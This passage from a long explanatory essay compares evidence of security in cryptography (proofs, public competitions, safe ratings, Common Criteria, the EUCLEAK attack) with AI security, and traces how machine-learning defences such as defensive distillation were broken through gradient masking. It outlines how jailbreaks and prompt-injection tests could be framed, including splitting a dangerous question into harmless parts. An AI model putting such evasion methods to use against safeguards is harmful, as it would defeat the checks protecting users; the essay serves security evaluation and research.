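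Koblitz and Menezes would keep proofs. They accept that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. They object to the word "proof" because it suggests to outsiders complete certainty and an argument that only specialists may question. They would rather call it an "argument" and drop the term "provable security". They also accuse their opponents of inconsistency for regarding proofs as the gold standard while treating errors in them as minor.

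Goldreich replies that cryptography needs rigour more than other fields because attackers deliberately create situations that the designer didn't expect. A designer can reasonably make assumptions about an attacker's computing power but not about their strategy, and intuition is a poor guide to what an opponent will try. On this view, mistakes in proofs are a reason to check them more carefully. Goldreich adds that schemes built on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, but gives no figures.

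Boaz Barak, then at Princeton, was more conciliatory in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* (2007). He suggested asking what exactly a security proof proves, whether there is reason to believe its assumptions, and whether it is correct. He conceded that cryptographers have sometimes modelled attacks badly, but argued that precise definitions and proofs are the only systematic way to find and correct such weaknesses.

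The two camps also disagree about proofs that assume an idealised hash function, as Bellare and Rogaway's does. Researchers have constructed schemes that are provably secure with an ideal hash function but insecure with any real one. Koblitz and Menezes, who are otherwise more critical of proofs, are not worried by this, because all the examples are contrived and decades of effort have produced no natural one. Goldreich thinks a contrived counterexample is enough to refute a general principle. He would stop treating such proofs as evidence of security but keep using them as a sanity check.

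Koblitz and Menezes seem right about how people used the proofs. Krawczyk's theorem was correct, but it didn't justify telling users that their software was safe. The history of OCB2 and OAEP supports their opponents on a different point. In both cases someone found the fault by reading the proof, which was possible only because the designers had written down why they thought the scheme was secure. A red team's report that it found nothing gives later readers much less to check.

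### Who would referee a jailbreak game?

In the lecture slides *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, Sebastian Szyller (2026) of Aalto University contrasts cryptography with AI security. Szyller says that anyone who breaks a cryptographic scheme has solved a problem that nobody had managed to solve, whereas the best evidence a company can give that an AI system meets legal requirements is "we ran some attacks and it was fine". Szyller adds that even cryptography's guarantees hold only for correct implementations, and that checking those takes audits and official testing programmes.

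Most of a game for jailbreaks is easy to write down. The referee sets up a particular model with its filters. The attacker sends up to a million prompts, choosing each one after reading the previous answers, and wins if any answer is harmful. Program B could play the referee in the encryption game because that referee only has to compare the attacker's guess with the coin. In the jailbreak game, the referee has to recognise harmful answers, and we have no precise definition of harm.

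The obvious definitions of "harmful" have the same weakness as the early definitions of encryption. If "harmful" means containing a phrase from a list, a model can avoid every phrase on the list and still explain how to make poison. If it means whatever a particular classifier flags, the classifier's mistakes become part of the definition. A panel of experts might judge better, but nobody can put their judgement into a theorem. An attacker could also split a dangerous question into parts whose answers are each harmless on their own.

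Some failures of AI systems are easier to define. A program can check whether an AI agent sent a file to an address outside the company, so one could build a security game around that kind of prompt injection. For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no change to the pixels within a set limit will alter the label. It is harder to define "gives real help with making a nerve agent", because that depends on how much an answer adds to what the person asking already knows or could easily find, and the text of the answer doesn't contain that information.

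## Why do cryptographers trust problems that nobody has proved hard?

Almost all everyday cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. Proofs are unlikely soon, because proving any public-key scheme secure would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. (In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it.) Cryptographers trust these assumptions because capable people have publicly tried for years to refute them and failed.

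### Competitions that reward attackers

In 1997 NIST asked cryptographers for a cipher to replace DES, the US government's standard, whose 56-bit keys had become too short. The following year a purpose-built machine found a DES key by trial and error in 56 hours. Fifteen designs qualified. The teams had to publish them in full, so everyone was attacking the same fixed designs, and each team had a reason to break the others' work. At the first conference, in August 1998, Deutsche Telekom presented a cipher called Magenta, and rivals found an attack on it before the conference ended. NIST chose five finalists in 1999, and in October 2000 it selected Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which is now known as AES.

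Published attacks also show how close cryptographers have come to breaking a cipher. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, so cryptographers test attacks on versions with fewer rounds. By 2000, a group that included designers of Twofish, a rival finalist, could break seven rounds faster than by trying every key, though the attack needed an impractical amount of data. An attack from 2011 covers all ten rounds but is only about four times faster than trying every key. Cryptographers still call that a "break" because it takes less effort than the designers claimed an attacker would need.

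NIST started a similar competition in 2016 for public-key schemes that could withstand quantum computers. It accepted 69 entries and narrowed them over several rounds, while researchers posted attacks on a public forum. Beullens (2020) announced an attack on a scheme called Rainbow in one such post, *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, and thanked the scheme's designers for reviewing a draft of the paper. NIST published the first three standards in 2024.

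### What earlier confidence had rested on

In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced readers of *Scientific American* to the RSA encryption scheme. He printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129, and the scheme's inventors offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. Decrypting it required finding the number's two prime factors. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors, after about 600 volunteers had run about 1,600 computers for eight months.

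Rivest's estimate was out of date within six months. In February 1978 he and his co-inventors, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, published a paper on RSA that included a faster factoring method by Richard Schroeppel. To factor a number n, it needs about

exp(√(ln n × ln ln n))

operations. For 129 digits this is about 7 × 10¹⁷, which would take 23,000 years at a million operations per second. That is less than a trillionth of the time in Gardner's column.

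The volunteers used a later algorithm and about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ machine instructions. An instruction differs slightly from an operation in Schroeppel's formula, but the 1978 paper's estimate of the work was roughly right. Its estimates in years were much less useful because they assumed a single computer, and by 1994 strangers could pool hundreds of computers over the internet. The confidence of 1977 had rested on one slow method and the computers of the day. RSA survived because its users could move to longer keys.

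Rainbow's record looked better. This digital signature scheme dates from 2005 and was one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum competition. In 2022 Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, showed how to recover a secret key in 53 hours on average. The attack makes a guess that turns the problem into a much smaller system of equations. A laptop needs about three and a half hours to check each guess, and about one guess in 15 works.

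The 53-hour attack was on the smallest version from the competition's second round. The designers had since enlarged it slightly for the final round, and Beullens estimated that breaking the larger version would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. That was still far too little for a scheme that was supposed to be infeasible to break. The best earlier attack on the final-round version needed about 2¹²⁷ elementary steps, and the new one needed about 2⁶⁹.

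Researchers had attacked Rainbow and its predecessors in the early 2000s. Beullens writes that this work "seemed to have stabilized" after 2008, and it picked up again only when Rainbow entered the competition. So for much of the time Rainbow went unbroken, the reason was probably that few researchers were trying to break it.

The competition produced a warning about Rainbow in 2020, when Beullens announced an attack that cut the security of three versions by 20, 40 and 55 bits. Even the least affected version became about a million times easier to break. *Improved Cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow* (Beullens, 2020) concluded that all three now fell short of NIST's requirements. Rainbow's designers disagreed, and the scheme remained a finalist. NIST standardized the other two signature finalists (SandboxAQ, *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis*).

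SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, lasted slightly longer. It grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo to use secret maps between elliptic curves. On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

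Much of the confidence in SIKE came from a slightly different problem, finding a secret map between two curves from the curves alone. That problem looked very hard, and still did after the attack. But for SIKE to work, each user also had to publish where the map sent certain points. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in an area of geometry that few cryptographers followed. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that the extra points endangered some variants of the scheme, though not SIKE itself. Microsoft had offered $50,000 since 2021 for breaking a scaled-down version, and nobody had claimed the money before the new attack solved the challenge in minutes.

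### What AI models found in 2026

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One targets HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for more post-quantum signature schemes. The attack recovers a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026) reported that the work on HAWK took the model 60 hours and that each discovery cost about $100,000.

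The other result made an attack on AES 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still covers only seven of the ten rounds, as the attacks of 2000 did, and still needs an impractical amount of data. The same model had seriously weakened a young scheme but barely weakened AES, which cryptographers had attacked for more than 25 years.

On November 30 Anthropic published further results, this time on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of NIST's post-quantum standards are based on lattice problems. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the work to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack needs a quantum computer, and for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, the computation it requires grows far more slowly with the size of the problem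 than cryptographers had expected. At the sizes used in the standards, however, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few, so the older attacks still require much less computation.

The group also mentions that attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers have improved slightly. The improvements build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Many theorists had treated the conjecture as a safe assumption.

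### What is public and what is not

The findings that caused the most alarm are secret. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secrets and breaks other countries' codes, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

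The two messages are compatible if the danger is some years away, because the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, saw the messages as contradictory.

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up their own systems' migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

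According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused. The joint statement doesn't mention the request, but it argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

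Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected algorithms, described the attacks or said what resources they require. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the available clues, none of them confirmed. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone might have found an attack by ordinary computers on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word in a specialized sense.

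The NSA's guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. That would be odd advice if the agency knew of a fast attack on RSA at every key size, but it doesn't rule out a weakness in shorter keys.

### What a new kind of attacker does to an old record

A record of failed attacks is weak evidence about flaws that only a different sort of attacker would find. Cryptographers had already learned this from quantum computing. In 1994, the year the volunteers factored RSA-129, Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, which nothing in the earlier failures to factor large numbers had suggested.

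AI models are another new kind of attacker, and they run on existing computers. In September 2026, Pimpale argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might break. Two days before the joint statement, NIST (2026) called it "both prudent and urgent" for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections, given how quickly AI tools for analysis were improving.

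Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, is more hopeful. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny and adapting to new discoveries, and that AI adds to that scrutiny. The work on AES supports this, since a powerful model attacked it and made little progress. Anthropic also found no better attack, quantum or otherwise, on the main schemes that use unstructured lattices, and it found results that strengthen their theoretical basis. CIRG counted all this as "meaningful evidence" for their security, so failed attacks by AI models can start a new record of survival for a scheme.

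Outsiders can use that record only if they know how extensive the model's attempts were. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they had attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to keep the December findings secret for now, but in the meantime people who rely on RSA or elliptic curves know that the record of at least one widely used system is weaker evidence of security than they thought, and they can't tell which system it is.

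### How AI systems compare

AI systems have little like AES's record. Everyone who attacked Rijndael had the whole design, whereas most leading developers keep their models' parameters and filters secret. AES has not changed since it became a standard in 2001, but developers replace AI models within months and, as Rando and colleagues observed, update many of them without announcing it. Rainbow had been in NIST's competition for more than four years when Beullens broke it, which is longer than most versions of a commercial chatbot stay in service.

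A popular chatbot probably faces many more attempted attacks than Rainbow did. But most come from people with little skill, and only the developer can see the failed ones, so they don't form a public record. Few specialists have time to study any one version closely before the next replaces it.

Results from successful attacks also carry over to the next version of a model better than results from failed ones. An attacker will naturally try a jailbreak that worked on this year's model on its successor, but if nobody managed to jailbreak this year's model, the successor may still have a new weakness because the developer trained it differently. Testers also have no agreed way to tell how close a failed attack on a model came to succeeding. Cryptographers, by contrast, could see that attacks on AES had reached only seven of its ten rounds, and that Rainbow had lost 20 bits of security before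 it was broken.

AI developers do have the advantage of being able to respond faster. Otto (2026) wrote in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the December warnings had made "agility, not faith in any single algorithm, the real measure of readiness". Changing the cryptography in old equipment is slow, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish. A developer can replace a weak filter far sooner, but nobody outside the company will have attacked the new one yet.

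## How do engineers rate the effort needed to break a secure system?

A bank needs a safe to hold out only until a guard or the police arrive, and it can't wait twenty years to see whether anyone breaks in. Engineers therefore rate safes by how long skilled people with good tools need to open them, and they have developed similar ratings for chips and software.

### Minutes of work on a safe

In the United States, safe ratings usually come from UL 687, a standard from the safety organisation UL. Safe and Vault Store, a dealer, explains that a TL-15 safe (TL stands for "tool") has to resist tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30, counting only the time when a tool is touching the safe. According to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, two testers attack the safe after getting its drawings and time to plan. The clock stops while they change tools, so a real burglary would take a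 good deal longer. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* describes a TL-15 safe as offering "a limited degree of protection".

The rating also depends on where the testers attack. UL (2009) lists plain TL-15 and TL-30 ratings as covering attacks on the door and front face. A safe needs "X6" after its rating to show that testers attacked the whole body. Further classes cover attacks with cutting torches and explosives. A burglar who cuts through the back of a plain TL-30 safe in ten minutes hasn't refuted the rating, because the 30-minute claim doesn't apply to the back.

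ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), which deals with buildings, says that whether a break-in succeeds within a given time depends on the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. A resistance time means little without these details, as does a jailbreak success rate without the attack budget.

One reason safes are easier to rate than software is that every burglar has to repeat the 15 minutes of work on every safe. A flaw in a program may take months to find, but afterwards other people can often exploit it in seconds.

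### Adding up an attacker's points

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, including operating systems and the chips in passports. A developer states what the product protects and how strong an attacker it should withstand. An accredited laboratory then examines the product, and a certification body oversees the work. The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme builds on the standard (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026).

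The laboratory rates an attack by adding up points for five factors. The evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), gives these values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
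| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The total is the attack potential an attacker needs. Up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. The developer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The first two require resistance to Basic attackers, AVA_VAN.3 to Enhanced-Basic, AVA_VAN.4 to Moderate, and AVA_VAN.5 to High. An AVA_VAN.5 product fails if evaluators break it with an attack rated at 21 points, because it must resist High attackers.

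The manual works through an example in which people log in at a terminal with a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7654 are forbidden. In the worst case, everyone picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. Finding the right number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

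That time earns 1 point. The attacker can be a layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, which adds nothing. The manual's total is 1 because it gives no points for access. Yet it calls the access "easy", which is worth another point. It also defines "easy" as less than a day, so 42 hours at the terminal should count as "moderate" and earn 4. The manual says that a total of 1 falls below Basic, although its table starts Basic at 0. None of this changes the verdict, because a system that falls to an attack worth 1, 2 or 5 points fails every level. But if the official example is this loose, two laboratories could easily disagree about an attack near a boundary.

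The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them to the technology. It also says that several weaknesses that each score high may together deserve a lower score, because one weakness can make another easier to exploit. Its treatment of motivation is more convincing. The manual says that motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack, except at the extremes, so evaluators mostly ask what skills and resources an attacker would bring. This avoids the endless argument about "sufficiently motivated" attackers that Herley complained of.

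The points for knowledge are harder to defend. An attack that requires information known to only a few of the developer's staff gets 11 points, more than one that requires experts in several fields. This conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle that security shouldn't depend on a secret design, which can't be replaced after a leak as a key can. If an attack scores 21 points and 11 of them come from such a secret, a leak lowers the score to 10. The same product then resists only Basic attackers, where before it resisted Moderate ones.

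A public chatbot can't easily earn a high rating on this table. Anyone can use the website with an ordinary computer, so a jailbreak that needs no inside information earns points only for time and expertise. A jailbreak that a proficient person finds in a week scores 1 + 3 = 4, which is Basic, and one that takes an expert three months scores 10 + 6 = 16, which is Moderate. To be rated beyond High, the chatbot would have to resist a single expert for more than six months. If the expert then posts a jailbreak that anyone can paste in, the next attacker's score is 0.

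The table handles that last case badly because elapsed time includes both finding an attack and carrying it out. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, European guidance for evaluators, notes that Common Criteria stopped separating the two phases with version 3.1. The guidance still separates them for this kind of hardware. Ratings of jailbreaks should also separate them, whether effort is measured in points, dollars or computation.

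### What testers add

Evaluators can't score an attack until someone has thought of it. At the lowest levels, they search public information for known weaknesses. At higher levels, they also study the design documents, work out where a flaw might be, and attack the product to check. During this penetration testing, they act as an attacker with the chosen potential.

Evaluators must describe each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result. They also report which configurations they attacked, how deeply they tested them and how much effort they spent, which would help a regulator who has to estimate a red team's chance of finding a flaw. Their report also lists "residual vulnerabilities", which are known weaknesses that only a stronger attacker than the certificate covers could exploit. A certified product may therefore have known vulnerabilities.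 Developers of AI systems could publish a similar list, at least in outline, which would give customers more information than a statement that the model passed.

But evaluators don't have to look for attacks beyond the chosen level. They often estimate the effort of a full attack instead of carrying it out, so the score depends partly on their judgement.

Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Unlike a penetration test, a bounty can run for as long as the product is in use, and it attracts people with methods that the company's own testers may not have. Böhme describes how one outsider, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024. Billions of people use these browsers, and Google already had a well-regarded red team looking for such flaws.

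The browser makers then fixed what Paul had found, and such fixes are the most reliable benefit of paying outsiders. A bounty is a worse measurement than a penetration test, because the company usually never hears about failed attempts. Bounties for jailbreaks have the same problem.

### A proved kernel and a leaking processor

Software can also come with a proof of security, as the operating-system kernel seL4 did before the Spectre attack. Toby Murray and colleagues gave the proof in 2013. It covered confidentiality and integrity, where integrity means that a program can't change another's data unless the stated policy allows it. Böhme calls this the first proof of its kind for a fast, industrial-strength kernel. The seL4 team later won a major computing award for the system.

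The result depended on the policy matching what the users wanted and on the hardware behaving as the model described. Spectre got around the proof by exploiting timing in processors that start instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. The theorem was still true of the model, but on these processors seL4 no longer guaranteed the confidentiality that people thought the theorem had established.

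Böhme explains why adding "timing must not depend on secrets" to the requirements is not a simple repair. Someone has to turn the requirement into rules that a computer can check. One rule could forbid the processor from running ahead on a choice that depends on a secret, which would deal with Spectre. Another could require that secrets never affect how often the processor finds data in its fast temporary memory, which would deal with a related attack called Meltdown. Processors have many other shortcuts, and manufacturers will invent more, so the list of rules has no obvious end.

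Common Criteria evaluators have more freedom, because the manual does not restrict the method of attack. In principle they could have attacked seL4 through the processor's timing, but somebody would have had to think of Spectre first. The proof forced attackers to look outside the kernel's own logic, which is very valuable, but it gave no estimate of how long an attack from there would take.

### Eighty evaluations and one flaw

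Smart-card chips go through some of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations, but outsiders have still broken several. In 2017, researchers published ROCA, a practical method of factoring widely used RSA keys. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) counts ROCA among the most important flaws that independent researchers have found in products that had undergone such evaluations.

Roche's own attack is more instructive because the paper records what it required. Its main target was the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. It contains an Infineon chip that should protect its secrets even when an attacker has the device. Roche found that the time taken by one step in Infineon's signature software depended on a secret number. By measuring the variation with a probe placed over the chip, Roche could calculate the signing key and make a working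 copy of the device for a given account.

The flaw had been there for at least 14 years. In that time the chips and the faulty part of the software went through about 80 evaluations, all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

If the evaluations had been independent and each had even a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. So either the chance was far lower than 10% each time or the evaluations weren't independent, and probably both. The laboratories were checking versions of the same software, and Roche quotes a 2020 paper in which other specialists considered the underlying algorithm safe against this kind of attack. An evaluator who shared that belief had little reason to spend weeks trying one. The eightieth evaluation probably added almost nothing to what the first few had established about this flaw.

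The attack itself was fairly cheap. Roche puts the basic equipment at about €10,000, including the computer. The work on the YubiKey used an oscilloscope that added €30,000, but Roche was confident that the cheaper oscilloscope would have worked. The attacker had to open the device and measure it for a few minutes, and the calculation afterwards took about a day. Developing the method took two years, with long pauses, and Roche first practised on a smart card with a similar chip that let the experimenter choose the keys.

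Putting these figures into the manual's table gives only an illustration, because evaluators of such chips use guidance adapted to the hardware. An expert adds 6 points, specialised equipment 4, and a few minutes with the device 1, for a total of 11 before counting time. If the work would take four months without the pauses, the total is 24, or High, and the chip should have failed AVA_VAN.5. If it would take five months, the total is 26, or Beyond High, and the chip could keep its certificate with the flaw listed as residual.

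Someone who already has the finished method and software might need only a week. That brings the total to 12, and the chip would fail even AVA_VAN.3. This estimate may be too pessimistic about the chip. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how the security company NCC Group took on a request to reproduce Roche's attack, and calls the work "particularly crafty". If a newcomer needs two months to rebuild the tools, the total is 18, or Moderate. On any of these figures, publication considerably lowered the resistance of an unchanged chip.

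Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working repair. It offered a repaired chip for testing. Roche declined because the repair would be hard to check without the source code, and left the checking to the evaluation laboratories, which see the code. Owners of existing YubiKeys couldn't install a repair because the device's software can't be updated. Yubico, the manufacturer, had switched new devices to its own software in May.

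### Are the ratings worth having?

Roche advised owners to keep using their keys. The keys mainly protect against phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into handing over their passwords, and the new attack doesn't make phishing easier. A thief would need the device itself, and often the owner's password as well. Logging in without a key would expose most people to phishing, which is much more common than the new attack. Roche also recommended keeping products with the flaw rather than switching to ones without a secure chip.

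This is a fair argument for ratings in general. Buyers can't spend months attacking every product they consider, and even a rough scale lets them match the protection to what they have to lose. Insurers use safe ratings this way. They may require a TL-listed safe for certain levels of coverage, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. Even a rating that later proves too generous may have helped buyers avoid a worse product.

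The usual criticism is that companies pay for the evaluation of their own products. UL grew out of a bureau set up in 1894 by American fire insurers, who lose money when a product is weaker than its rating. UL now sells testing to manufacturers, and UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* says evaluation will help "build buyer confidence". Developers normally pay for Common Criteria evaluations too, and they choose the evaluation level and describe the threats. A laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one.

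Accreditation and public oversight should limit this, and some certification bodies can have an evaluator's work redone. EUCLEAK isn't good evidence of leniency. Roche describes the laboratories as highly skilled, and they missed a flaw in something that independent specialists had also considered safe. A stricter client might not have helped them find it, but a laboratory with different methods, or with a reason to doubt the accepted view of the algorithm, would have had a better chance.

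## Why have machine-learning defences failed after passing their authors' tests?

The flaw in Infineon's software went undetected through 14 years of expert evaluation. Defences for machine-learning models have usually been broken much sooner, even though their designers had attacked them first and reported excellent results. Those attacks often failed for reasons that had little to do with whether the defence could resist a better attack.

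### A gradient that rounded to zero

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and turns the scores into probabilities. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of a chosen label. Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient to change the image slightly in the direction that helps most, then recalculate the gradient and repeat until the label changes.

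In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed making these gradients very small. Their method, defensive distillation, trains one network on ordinary labels, then trains a second network of the same size on the first one's probabilities, such as "80% a seven, 20% a one". This should make the second network less sensitive to small changes. The method cut the attack success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs. The team attributed this to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰.

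In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the defence also withstood another published attack, the fast gradient sign method. The same month, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* showed that a slightly modified standard attack could make a distilled network misread 96.4% of digits as a digit of the attacker's choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In August, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented three new attacks that succeeded on every image tested.

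They also worked out why the older attacks had failed. A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the formula

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. The designers of defensive distillation got their best results by training at T = 100 and running the finished network at T = 1. To make confident predictions during training, in spite of the division by 100, the network learned to produce scores about 100 times larger. At T = 1 nothing shrinks them again.

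Suppose an ordinary network scores the correct label 5 points higher than the next label. The next label's probability is then roughly e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. After distillation, the gap is about 500 points and that probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, too small for a 32-bit number. The computer rounds it to zero, and usually rounds the gradient to zero too.

An attack that receives a gradient of zero has no direction to move in, so it stops. The tester records that the attack failed, although images that would fool the network still exist almost as close to the originals as before. Dividing the scores by T before calculating the gradient made one of the old attacks work again.

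In the original experiments, raising the temperature seemed to make attacks fail, with success rates falling from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with one of their own attacks, temperature had no effect on how much an image had to change for the attack to succeed. The original success rates had fallen because the one attack used worked badly with large scores.

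The extra test from July 2016, which used the fast gradient sign method, was no better. That attack also fails on distilled networks. It kept failing after Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T, and they couldn't explain why. By the regulator's earlier calculation, such an attack's failure is almost no evidence that a defence works.

### The same fault in seven of nine defences

Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with white-box access, but none relied on a proof. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that seven of the defences left the attacker without a useful gradient, and that the team broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

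Hiding the gradient doesn't remove the images that fool a classifier, because the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the classifier's output changes in jumps, the gradient is zero between them, but a larger change to the image can still fool the classifier. An attacker can use another method to find that change.

One of the seven defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually left the row unchanged, and otherwise changed it abruptly. The designers combined this with adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked images until it labels them correctly. They reported 80% accuracy under attack, the share of images the model still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a set limit.

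Athalye and his co-authors calculated gradients as if the staircase were a smooth ramp, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the staircase kept accuracy at about 50%. Adding the staircase had made the model easier to attack, because the model was trained against an attack that the staircase weakened.

Other defences used randomness to hide the gradient. One resized and padded every image at random, so a gradient calculated for one version was wrong for the next. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Attackers reduced its accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over many random choices. Another defence cleaned up each image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9% once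 the attackers used an approximation.

The two defences that held up both relied on adversarial training, and their papers made modest claims. The better defence classified 47% of the photographs correctly under attack.

### How to tell that an attack is malfunctioning

The staircase paper already contained evidence that its white-box attack, which had full access to the model, was working badly. That attack cut the model's accuracy only to 80%, while an attack that could not see inside the model cut it to 67%. Full access can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker is free to ignore it.

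Most of the checks that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends compare attacks whose relative strength is known in advance. An attack that takes many small steps should work better than one that takes a single big step. Allowing larger changes to the image should raise the success rate, and with no limit it should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. Trying 100,000 random changes shouldn't turn up a misclassified image where following the gradient found none.

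Carlini and colleagues add that if an attack has run for enough steps, doubling the number shouldn't raise its success rate. They also suggest trying the attack on an undefended model, or on one that the testers have broken on purpose. If it fails there too, its failure against the defence isn't evidence that the defence works.

Testers can also understate the danger when they combine results. If one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both will succeed on every image. Both papers therefore recommend scoring each image by the strongest attack on it, then averaging across images.

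Passing these checks doesn't show that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy all of it. They also mention that the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Only four of the nine teams had published their complete code. Some defences may therefore stay unbroken because checking them is tedious.

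### Adaptive tests that weren't adaptive enough

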